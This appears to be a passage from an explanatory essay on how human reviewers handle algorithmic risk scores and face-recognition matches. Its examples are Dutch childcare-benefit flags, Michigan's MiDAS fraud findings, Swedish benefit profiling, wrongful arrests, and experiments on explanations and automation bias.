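Officials in Catalan prisons override RisCanvi even less often, 3.2% of the time according to Agudo and colleagues. But the errors they accept may harm different people. Martínez Garay found that RisCanvi identifies prisoners with a low risk of violence fairly well but gives high ratings to many who do not reoffend violently. A rating that is too high can help keep someone in prison, so reviewers need to be able to lower it, which a rule like VioGén's would not allow.

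The same problem would arise if judges used VioGén scores to decide whether to jail a man before trial. Martínez Garay considers false alarms acceptable when they lead to patrols outside a woman's home, because patrols hardly restrict the man's rights, but much harder to justify when they lead to his being jailed.

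## Welfare fraud flags whose reasons reviewers could not see

Dutch benefits staff knew less about the risk scores they reviewed than Spanish police officers, who know what goes into a VioGén score because they fill in the form themselves. From 2013 to 2019, software picked out benefit applications that were likely to contain mistakes, and staff checked them without knowing why they had scored high. In most cases the family lost some or all of its benefit. The checks were part of a wider scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud, which brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

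### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of working or studying parents, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the exact amount later, so a parent who makes a mistake can end up with a large debt. In 2013 the benefits office, then part of the tax authority, introduced a risk classification model to catch mistakes in childcare and rent benefit before debts built up.

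The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). Every month the model compared applications with past examples that the office had labelled correct or incorrect. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, and gave each application a score from 0 to 1. No indicator could produce a high score by itself. One employee told the investigators that the 100 highest-scoring applications went to staff each month. The office said that staff checked, in principle, everything above 0.8 and then the highest scores below that. Totals published later average more than 300 childcare applications a month.

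One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and applicants who were not received higher risk scores. The office dropped it in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict mistakes. The data protection authority found that its use had been unlawful and discriminatory. The government told Amnesty International, for its report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this, and the distinction is hard to follow, since a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship sorts people by nationality.

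The Dutch Ministry of Finance's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), pointed out a second indicator linked to nationality, the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which the office used to tell how long someone had been in the country. The letter also reported that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among those staff checked.

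A caseworker who opened one of these applications could see what the applicant had entered, but not which indicators had raised the score. The tax authority confirmed in writing that caseworkers did not know why the system had selected a case. Caseworkers could phone the applicant or ask for documents. During the check, the office withheld payment on new applications, but parents who had only reported a change kept receiving the old amount. According to Amnesty, parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer.

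The flag was also easy to misread. The model estimated the risk of a mistake, but a parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had confused this with the risk of fraud. The benefits office quotes that finding in its study of the model, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024).

### What the model caused and what the law caused

Until the end of 2019, the office applied childcare benefit law very strictly. If a document was missing, or a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution, staff could stop the benefit and demand the money back. Amnesty reports that a missing signature on a childcare contract was enough. Families on low incomes often owed the most, because they had received the most. If staff had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, the office assumed intent or gross negligence without checking,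 and refused to let them repay in instalments.

None of these rules came from the model, and they also applied to parents the office had selected in other ways. For example, the office investigated childcare agencies and their customers. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, it looked into all 6,047 applicants of that nationality.

Most victims of the scandal probably never had an application selected by the model. The model selected applications from about 80,000 people, of whom some 5,500 are officially recognized as victims. By June 2021, 19,000 parents had already received compensation, so the model selected applications from at most about three in ten victims.

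For its 2024 study, the office compared 600 childcare applications that the model had selected with 600 that staff had checked because the benefit was large. Both groups contained equal numbers of cases with each outcome, such as a stopped or reduced benefit. The office had chosen one subgroup because its members were victims. Without that subgroup, 146 of the 500 applicants selected by the model had since been recognized as victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group. The office found no sign that staff had treated the model's selections more harshly.

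In both groups in that comparison, staff were checking applications that someone had already marked as risky, because the office regarded a large benefit as a sign of risk. So the study can't show how they would have treated the same families without any flag. It also can't show whether one group lost benefits more often, because the office fixed the number of cases with each outcome in advance.

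The model helped decide who faced the strict rules, and the rules determined how much those people lost. A parent wrongly flagged under milder rules would have had a late payment and some paperwork. The office would still have ruined families under the strict rules without the model, though perhaps fewer of them would have been poor or foreign. Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. In the government's reply, *Reactie op uw rapport* (2021), DG Toeslagen thanked Amnesty for its conclusions and recommendations.

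Nobody knows how many of the flags were wrong. The model selected about 93,000 childcare and rent applications, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them. Nearly 6,000 families received more money, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023). The share of benefits reduced or stopped may overstate the model's accuracy, because under the strict rules a lost form could lead to a "correction" for a family that was entitled to the full amount. The office decided not to judge whether individual decisions had been right, because the law and the available information might have changed since.

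Its sample included 100 childcare cases where staff had stopped the benefit after a flag. In those cases, 30 parents challenged the decision and 21 succeeded. This gives a rough minimum for wrong decisions in this group, since other parents may have had good grounds but never objected.

Such mistakes may also have made the model worse. The office kept training it on new examples of correct and incorrect applications. If the office counted an honest family's application as incorrect because of a lost form, similar families would have got higher scores the next time.

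### Michigan's two error rates

Michigan's unemployment agency let its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide some fraud cases alone and involved staff in others. The two groups of cases can be compared, which the Dutch records do not allow. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state later reviewed many of the findings.

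| Fraud findings | Number reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |

The first row comes from the Associated Press (2017) and the second from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The second review was about half finished at the time. The Associated Press put that review's error rate at about 44% on the same day, but the higher figure comes from the agency's own counts of 6,872 reversals out of 14,454.

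The reviews covered cases that had ended in a finding of fraud, so they would not include any wrong flags that staff had rejected. They are therefore not enough to conclude that staff halved the error rate. Staff may have reduced it by far more, or not at all.

The 47.5% error rate in fraud findings involving staff does not show how often staff accepted wrong flags, because that also depends on how many of the flags they received were wrong. If staff received 100 flags as unreliable as the software's own decisions, 93 would be wrong and 7 right. If they accepted all 7 right flags, they would have to accept only about 6 of the wrong ones for 47.5% of their findings to be wrong, a wrong-score acceptance rate of about 7%. But if the agency sent them more reliable flags, of which 47.5% were wrong, and they approved every one, their wrong-score acceptance rate would be 100% and 47.5% of their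 findings would still be wrong. The agency also did not say how much staff had done in these cases. Even if staff rejected most of the wrong flags, nearly half of the people accused with staff involvement should not have been.

In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages that employers reported by the quarter. This can make an honest person look guilty. Suppose a welder earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job, and truthfully reports no earnings while he claims benefits. Averaging gives him wages of $500 a week, even for the eight weeks in which he earned nothing. A staff member who compares the $500 with his claim will see a contradiction that seems to confirm the flag. Unless the screen shows that the figure is an average, the staff member has little reason to ask the employer for weekly pay records.

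According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records pointed to a fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state's auditor told the agency to explain better to people why it was accusing them.

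The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency responded by stopping automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and leaving them to trained staff. It later wrote its reforms into a court agreement, which it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). But if staff see only an averaged wage, they can do no more than approve the software's findings.

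### Sweden's profile and the call for a ban

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning to score parents who claimed benefit for days off work to care for a sick child. A high enough score automatically triggered an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*. In November 2024 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that the system disproportionately and wrongly flagged women, people of foreign background, low earners and people without a degree. It was also bad at finding men and rich people who had cheated. Lighthouse Reports (2024) adds that claimants did not know an algorithm had flagged them.

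Amnesty International reports that a Swedish inspectorate had already concluded in 2018 that the algorithm did not treat people equally, and that the agency called the analysis flawed. In 2024 the agency told Computer Weekly that its system was lawful and that revealing the details would help people avoid detection. It also said that anyone entitled to benefits would get them even if the system had flagged their application. That implies that investigators eventually reject every wrong flag, but the agency does not seem to have published figures to support this.

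The data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025 and closed it on 18 November without ruling on whether the profiling was legal. Its closing decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), shows that the welfare agency had stopped using the system that summer, not in November as news reports often say. The welfare agency told Computer Weekly that it had wanted to assess whether the profile complied with the European Union's new AI law. It has no plans to bring the profile back, partly because employers now send it data on absences.

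Reviewers can check absence data. An investigator can show a mother her employer's record for a particular day, and she can explain it or show that it is wrong. She can do little to contest a flag based on her resemblance to people who cheated in the past.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) defines risk profiling as targeting people mainly because of group probabilities rather than something they did. It calls for a ban on such profiling in social security, policing and migration. Amnesty considers human review an insufficient safeguard and notes that there is little published evidence that these systems work. Its main objection is that profiling discriminates by design, which better-informed reviewers would not fix.

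The Dutch benefits office takes the opposite view. It has promised never to use the old model again except for research, but says it receives too many applications to check them all by hand and still needs a way to choose which ones to check. In December 2024 it was running a second pilot of a new model for rent benefit. It says staff must always assess the applications a model selects.

### How a gap in a file becomes confirmation

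Nora Lind, the invented claimant from the first section, has a 22% probability of fraud. Her caseworker sees only the flag, looks through her file and notices a missing bank statement. Suppose half of all fraudulent claimants have a document missing, but so do 40% of honest ones, because people lose things. The missing statement should raise the probability from 22% to 26%. But a caseworker who is wondering why the software flagged her may assume the missing statement is the reason.

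The missing statement may deserve no extra weight. If Nora's score already reflects missing documents, the caseworker is counting the same evidence twice, and can't know this without seeing what went into the score. Dutch staff had the same problem with nationality. They could see it in the file, because the right to benefit depends partly on lawful residence, and until October 2018 the model also used it to calculate the score.

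The Dutch office caused many of the gaps itself. Staff had written to ask parents for information in 92 of the 100 sampled childcare cases where the office stopped the benefit after a flag. Only two parents replied in full, and 88 sent nothing or too little. The law required the office to send a reminder and wait, but it sent one in only 6 of those 88 cases. Parents might not reply because they had something to hide, but also because they were ill, had moved or had misunderstood the letter.

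Reminders were just as rare for families the office checked because of the size of their benefit, so these figures do not prove that the model's flag changed how staff interpreted a missing reply. Experiments conducted after the scandal tested more directly how Dutch civil servants respond to algorithmic advice.

Review can still be useful when the reasons for a score are hidden. The screeners in Allegheny County saw no explanation of their scores either, but they still investigated many families whose scores were too low, because they also had the family's records and information from a phone call. Without knowing what had raised the score, a Dutch caseworker could have phoned the childcare centre to ask whether a child attended and who paid. But staff phoned the parent or someone else in only 96 of the 600 sampled childcare cases. A caseworker who can't see the reasons has to check the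 whole application instead of just the doubtful part, which takes time away from other files.

### When explanations help

The obvious remedy is to show reviewers why a case scored high, and European law will require agencies to give reviewers more information in some cases. In an early test of this remedy, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians from American hospitals written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to estimate how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were in each patient.

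Some cases came with AI scores, including some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models gave a high pneumonia score to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a chest X-ray highlighting the areas that had most influenced the score. With a biased model, these areas were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have alerted the clinicians to the error. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows by how many percentage points the scores changed that figure.

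| AI score shown | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased scores. The margin of error runs from 3 points worse to 7 points better, so the explanations may have done nothing or may have reversed more than half of the loss. A highlighted X-ray is also a poor explanation because it shows which part of the image mattered but not why, and a clinician cannot quickly check it.

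Explanations seem to help much more when they make an AI's output easy to check. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when following them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the output. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had tested this in 2023 with 731 people who solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Easy-to-follow explanations helped when the maze was hard, because people could trace the suggested route and see whether it hit a wall, but few welfare decisions have such a clear test.

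An explanation that merely sounds sensible can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered difficult questions with the help of a language model. They relied more on the model's answers when these came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which gave them a specific reason to doubt the answer.

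Explanations may also hide discrimination. Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl (2024) had people guess occupations from short biographies with the help of an AI that listed the words behind its suggestion. People overrode more of the suggestions that fitted gender stereotypes when the listed words were obviously about gender, but followed more of the wrong stereotypical suggestions when the words seemed relevant to the job. The list did not help them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Similarly, a Dutch caseworker might well have objected to "not a Dutch citizen" as a reason for suspicion but accepted "recent citizen service number", which sounds like routine administration.

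Habit can also undo the benefit. Spatola's own research found that people who got direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time, and were then worse at noticing even its obvious errors. A caseworker may stop reading the reasons after seeing the same three on 500 flags.

The most useful explanation for Michigan's staff would have been a single line noting that the weekly wage was a quarterly average. Staff would then have known which number to doubt and whom to call. A full list of the software's indicators and their weights would have taken longer to read, and staff might still have accepted the $500 as fact.

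## Police officers and face-recognition matches

A detective who receives a face-recognition match can compare the two photographs behind it, whereas the Dutch caseworkers could not see why an application had scored high. But most people are poor at judging whether two photographs of strangers show the same person, and the task is harder here because the software picks out people who look alike. To catch a wrong match, police usually need evidence from another source, and they don't always look for it.

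### From a photograph to a list of candidates

Suppose a bank camera films a woman cashing a stolen cheque. An officer submits a still from the video, called the probe image. The software turns the face into a template, a set of numbers that describes it, and compares this with the template of every photograph in a database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which indicates how alike the two templates are (Russell Webster). The system lists the most similar photographs, and an operator checks them before passing any on. British police search a national database of more than 16.5 million facial records.

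A similarity score depends only on the two pictures being compared. The chance that a candidate is the woman at the bank also depends on how many people the software searched through and whether her photograph is in the database, so a score of 0.97 does not mean there is a 97% chance that the two are the same person.

Say the database holds 10 million people and the system lists everyone above a certain score. With a false-match rate of one in a million, one in every million comparisons between different people scores high enough to make the list, so a search will produce about 10 false candidates. If the woman is in the database and the software finds her, the list will have about 11 names, 10 of them wrong. If she isn't, all the names will be wrong. A detective who hears "one in a million" may think a candidate is almost certainly guilty, but a name picked at random from the list has at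 best about a 1 in 11 chance of being hers. Her photograph would probably score near the top, but if she isn't in the database, someone else's will be at the top.

The false candidates are all lookalikes, because the software selected them for their resemblance to her. A larger database will usually contain closer lookalikes. With a billion photographs, the same false-match rate would produce about 1,000 false candidates, so the operator would have to shorten the list or require a higher score, either of which risks losing the right person. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, British police chiefs raised the required score in 2024 after tests showed more false matches for some demographic groups. That reduced both false and successful matches, and they lowered it again the same month after police feedback.

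Published error rates can also use the wrong denominator. Police in Western Australia tested live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* (2026) reports that the police scanned more than 905,000 faces and got 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. The police gave the error rate as 0.0009% of faces scanned, but an officer responding to an alert would need to know the share of alerts that were incorrect, which was 8 out of 209, or about 4%.

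### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman with fake identification took money from bank accounts in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran the photograph from a fake ID through Clearview AI, a system that searches billions of pictures from the internet. It returned a social-media photograph of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo police shared the lead with Fargo police.

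Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched with surveillance pictures of the thief as well as the picture on a fake ID, as police chief Dave Zibolski admitted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). The difference matters because a thief can put anyone's picture on a fake ID. If the picture was of Lipps, the detectives had the wrong woman even though the software matched it correctly.

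A Fargo detective then compared Lipps with the suspect and wrote in court documents that she seemed to match in facial features, body type and hairstyle, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*, which draws on police records obtained by the broadcaster WDAY. Her public defender, Jay Greenwood, told KFGO that police had done some cross-checking on Facebook and then "it kind of ended at that".

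The comparison added little evidence, because the software had chosen Lipps for her resemblance to a picture that the thief was using. Finding that she also resembled the thief was mostly the same evidence again. Lipps disputes the resemblance. In a lawsuit described in Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, she alleges that the woman on the surveillance footage had different features, build and tattoos.

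Police knew that Lipps lived more than 1,000 miles away. In Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, her lawyers said they had seen no sign that officers checked whether she was in North Dakota at the time of the thefts. The Fargo police did not contact her before the arrest. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she also alleges that no witness from the banks had identified her. A judge signed the warrant on 1 July, so the case had also passed through the prosecutor's office and a court.

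US marshals arrested her on 14 July. She spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota on 30 October. According to the police timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026), the Fargo department learned on 5 December that she was in the local jail, and her lawyer told them of an alibi on 12 December. Police first interviewed her on 19 December. Her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. The detective, the prosecutor and the judge agreed to drop the charges on 23 December, and she left jail the next day. The match may not account for all of her time in jail, since Gulf News reports that part of her time in Tennessee involved probation violations from an unrelated matter.

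West Fargo police had the same lead but did not charge her. They say they lacked the evidence to charge anyone in their own case. They may have been more careful, but unlike Fargo's detectives, they also knew which picture they had searched with.

The city and the detective deny breaking the law. In their answer to the lawsuit, they maintain that investigators used other methods alongside face recognition, and they acknowledge that the department had no written policy on the technology and no in-house training (Biometric Update, *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*).

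The Fargo Police Department now has a policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), under which a match is only a lead. Officers should submit every available picture of the suspect, and a supervisor must confirm that independent evidence supports the match before the case goes to a prosecutor. Training must cover automation bias. The policy's examples of ways to substantiate an identification include bank records and phone data, but also "review of open social media accounts". A detective could take that to include looking at a suspect's Facebook photographs, as apparently happened with Lipps.

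### How often police corroborate matches

No police force seems to publish the share of matches that its officers corroborate. The Washington Post came closest to an American figure in January 2025. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* reports that the Post identified 75 departments that use face recognition, 40 of which shared records of cases that led to arrests. Only 23 departments had records detailed enough to show whether officers had sought other evidence. Of those, 15 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, mostly against their own policies. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) adds that in most cases officers had not gathered basic information such as alibis.

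The Post's count of 15 out of 23 departments includes any department that made at least one such arrest. The figures show that the practice was widespread. But like Michigan's fraud reviews, they leave out the matches that officers checked and dropped, so they can't be used to calculate how often officers accept wrong matches.

British police search stored photographs more than 300,000 times a year. An inspection of those searches, reported by Biometric Update in November 2026, found that investigators did not always corroborate matches before acting. In an accompanying Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database, about a third did not know that a match does not count as legal evidence of identification. Nearly two thirds could not recall any face-recognition training in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested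 in the subject.

The inspectorate's announcement, HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, reports that less experienced investigators are more likely to request searches but did not always know that a match needs corroboration. Supervisors might catch their mistakes, but 22 forces sent in incomplete audit returns or none, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. In New York, a watchdog found that about 33% of the searches recorded by the police department's Intelligence Division in 2024 and 2025 had no supervisory review, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*.

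Some officers review a match only by looking at the photographs. In January 2026 Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away. The force defended the arrest by saying that officers had visually assessed the match. Choudhury said the suspect looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin and no beard. Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* also gives false-positive rates from research for the Home Office: 5.5% for Black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces. If officers reject false matches equally well for every group, the same disparity will appear in wrongful arrests.

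By April 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union knew of 14 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed face-recognition matches. Such counts are minimums, because a suspect without the kind of alibi that Lipps's bank records provided might never be able to prove that the match was wrong.

### A gun alert that reviewers rejected

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice when police drew their guns on him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found a bag of crisps. Omnilert, software that scans the school system's camera footage for weapons, had flagged him as possibly carrying a gun.

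According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), an alert about a possible gun in a camera image went out at 7:04 pm. By 7:06, the school system's head of safety, a safety manager and a police department official had reviewed and cancelled it. But at 7:17 the school's principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. When the first police arrived at 7:23, the incident was being reported as "a suspicious person with a weapon".

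Fifteen people received the alert, including the principal. Principals were sent alerts only for information, not to make decisions, but this one came as a text message with a link to the video. The principal watched the video, enlarged the image, tried to reach safety staff and spoke to police before noticing that the alert had been cancelled. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that zooming in on the picture on a phone could hide the cancellation message.

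The Fargo detective accepted a wrong match. In Allen's case, the Baltimore reviewers rejected a wrong alert within two minutes, but police came anyway. The case would still count as a success in an override log. More training in spotting false alerts would not have helped the three people who cancelled the alert, though it might have helped the principal. Sending alerts to other staff only after reviewers had confirmed them would have prevented this failure, but it would have delayed the response by a minute or two if the gun had been real.

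The reviewers also had an easier question to answer than the Fargo detective, who had to decide whether two pictures of women he had never met showed the same person. The reviewers knew roughly what a gun looks like and could watch what Allen did with his hands. Even so, the principal looked at the same footage and remained worried enough to report it.

### How people judge strangers' faces

People recognise friends and relatives easily, even in bad photographs, which can make them overconfident with strangers. David White and colleagues ran an early test with realistic candidate lists, published in 2015 as *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They used a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants saw a photograph and a list of similar faces selected by the software, and had to decide whether the same person was on the list. They got more than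 half of the lists of adults wrong. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, so practice alone had not taught them the skill.

A displayed result can sway an uncertain judgment. In the 2020 paper *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, John Howard and colleagues asked 376 volunteers to rate whether pairs of faces showed the same person. Some pairs carried a label with an earlier decision, supposedly from a computer or another person. The label moved ratings by a full step on the scale. It changed how much resemblance volunteers required before they called a pair a match, but did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. This change is risky when officers review a list of lookalikes, because many of the wrong candidates are similar enough that a small shift could make them seem like matches.

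In a more recent experiment with a related task, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, 2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI or from people, and the researchers made half of this guidance wrong.

| Source of guidance | Correct guidance followed, of 40 | Wrong guidance followed, of 40 |
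|---|---|---|
| AI | 30.5 | 17.9 |
| Humans | 30.2 | 16.7 |

People accepted the AI's wrong guidance about 45% of the time, or for about 18 of the 40 faces. They would have made many of those mistakes anyway. In an earlier experiment without guidance, people got roughly 67% to 72% of such faces right, which implies 11 to 13 mistakes in 40. The wrong guidance may have caused the other five to seven.

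Participants followed correct guidance much more often than wrong guidance, which required some ability of their own to tell the faces apart. Reviewers are more likely to accept a result when the evidence is unfamiliar because they lack that ability. An Allegheny screener could check a low score against a neglect report or a phone call, but an officer who can't tell two strangers apart has only a vague impression to check the software's result against. Overriding the result on that basis may also be unwise. Pearson and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment in which people with a simulated face-recognition aid did worse than the aid alone, because they overturned correct results and accepted wrong ones.

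It made no significant difference whether people thought the guidance came from an AI or from humans, and Howard's team had found the same for their labels. The Fargo detectives might have been just as ready to accept Lipps's name if an officer in West Fargo had suggested it from memory. But people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones when they had AI guidance, though not when they had human guidance.

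The experiment is only a partial guide to police work. The participants were online workers whose pay did not depend on their answers, and spotting a generated face is a different task from matching two photographs. Real face-recognition software is also right far more often than half the time, which would give officers more reason to trust it.

### Trained examiners and independent evidence

Specialists are better at these comparisons, so defenders of police face recognition can argue that specialists should make them. In the passport study, highly trained facial examiners scored 20 percentage points higher than both the students and the ordinary passport officers. P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found a similar gap in 2018 with difficult pairs of photographs. A typical examiner rated a pair showing the same person as more alike than a pair showing two different people 93% of the time,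 compared with 68% for students. The examiners had up to three months to finish the test.

They still get around three answers in ten wrong, which is 20 points better than an error rate of about 50%. Candidate lists can also influence professionals who use them. Pearson and colleagues cite research in which users of fingerprint systems wrongly accepted more candidates at the top of the list and missed more true matches further down.

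Evidence unrelated to appearance can help more than a better comparison of faces. In the example of the 10 million stored faces, suppose the thief is always in the database, so each search finds her and 10 lookalikes. The table uses invented pass rates to show what happens when police keep only the candidates who pass a check.

| Check | Thief passes | Each lookalike passes | Share of those passing who are the thief |
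|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Officer compares the photographs | 80% | 30% | 21% |
| Trained examiner compares the photographs | 90% | 5% | 64% |
| Officer compares them, then phone records place the person near the bank | 76% | 0.3% | 96% |

If the thief is in the database only half the time, the probability that the matched person is the thief falls from 21% to 12% after the officer's review, but only to 93% after the phone records are checked. Phone records help so much here because looking like the thief doesn't make someone more likely to have been near the bank. A second officer who studies the same two photographs, as European law will require for some biometric matches, may be fooled by the same resemblance.

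American courts have begun to require independent evidence. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a Kentucky detective over his arrest for cheque fraud, ruling that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Vizcay Osorio had shown that he was not at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the detective's own department already treated matches only as leads. Future cases may depend on whether an officer's visual comparison counts as corroboration. Based on these experiments, courts should give it little weight.

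Detroit adopted a stricter rule in a 2024 settlement after three wrongful arrests. Police there now need evidence independent of the software's lead to get a warrant. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that searches fell from 100 in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of those nine searches produced a lead, so it is too early to tell whether officers have become better at rejecting wrong matches or just see fewer of them.

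## Experiments that show reviewers deliberately wrong scores

Detroit's records can't show how often officers accept a wrong match, whereas experiments with planted errors can measure how often people accept wrong advice.

An experiment measures different things depending on what its comparison group sees. Suppose 100 caseworkers see a wrong fraud flag on an honest claimant's file, and 50 accept it. Another 100 hear the same accusation from a colleague, and 50 accept that too. A further 100 see only the file, and 20 of them suspect fraud. The flag has caused about 30 extra mistakes, even though caseworkers accepted it no more often than a colleague's accusation. A researcher who compared the flag only with the colleague's accusation would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the flag was harmless.

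### The same advice from an algorithm and from a person

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared algorithmic advice with human advice in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants read a prediction that a teacher would perform badly, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

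Alon-Barkat and Busuioc kept the prediction the same and varied only whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. A person might follow a prediction against the evidence out of laziness, caution or respect for expertise, but would then do so with either source, so any difference would be due to the algorithm. They found no sign in any of the three experiments that people followed the algorithm more than the expert, and concluded that there was no evidence of automation bias.

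That conclusion depends on defining automation bias as extra deference to machines. In the aviation research, a pilot who obeyed a false directive that the gauges contradicted had made an automation error, even if the pilot would also have obeyed a colleague. By that standard, participants who deferred equally to the algorithm and the expert could have shown a lot of automation bias or very little. Participants who gave some weight to the prediction about the teacher were also not necessarily wrong, because it was a forecast.

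A more recent, preregistered experiment did find extra deference to AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had teachers in Greece review identical student work that came with a deliberately wrong mark. They randomly varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from a human. Teachers could revise the mark, and the researchers measured how unfair the revised mark still was.

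The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that, in a study of 1,300 teachers, the gap left after they corrected harsh marks was 22% larger when the marks were labelled as AI-generated. For example, if teachers left a colleague's harsh mark 10 points too low on average, they would leave the AI's 12.2 points too low. Roughly four fifths of that remaining unfairness would therefore exist without the AI label.

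The label seems to have mattered only for harsh marks. According to the news site Silicon Canals, no subgroup of teachers showed a significant difference when the mark was too generous. Teachers may see a harsh colleague as unfair but a harsh machine as rigorous, though the experiment did not test this. A harsh mark is equivalent to a risk score that is too high, which can make someone lose a benefit or their freedom.

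The extra deference reached statistical significance among the teachers most comfortable with technology, but was close to zero among older teachers and those with low technological literacy. Rigissa Megalokonomou said in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* that the people promoting AI in schools "may be the least likely to catch its errors". That claim goes further than the evidence, because the margins of error for some of these groups overlap, as Silicon Canals notes. Teachers with doctorates were also overrepresented, making up 8% of the sample compared with about 2% of Greek schoolteachers.

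Other experiments give little reason to expect the label to have a large effect. In the face experiments by Pearson's and Howard's teams, whether the guidance seemed to come from a machine or from people made no significant difference. Reviewers may still accept many wrong scores, but attributing the same scores to a person would probably not help much.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, was about as strong for the human expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

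Selective adherence can lead to discrimination even when an algorithm treats groups equally. Suppose software gives wrongly low scores to 100 teachers from the majority and 100 from a minority. If reviewers accept 40 of the wrong scores for the majority and 55 for the minority, the errors harm 15 more minority teachers. An auditor who tested only the software would miss this disparity.

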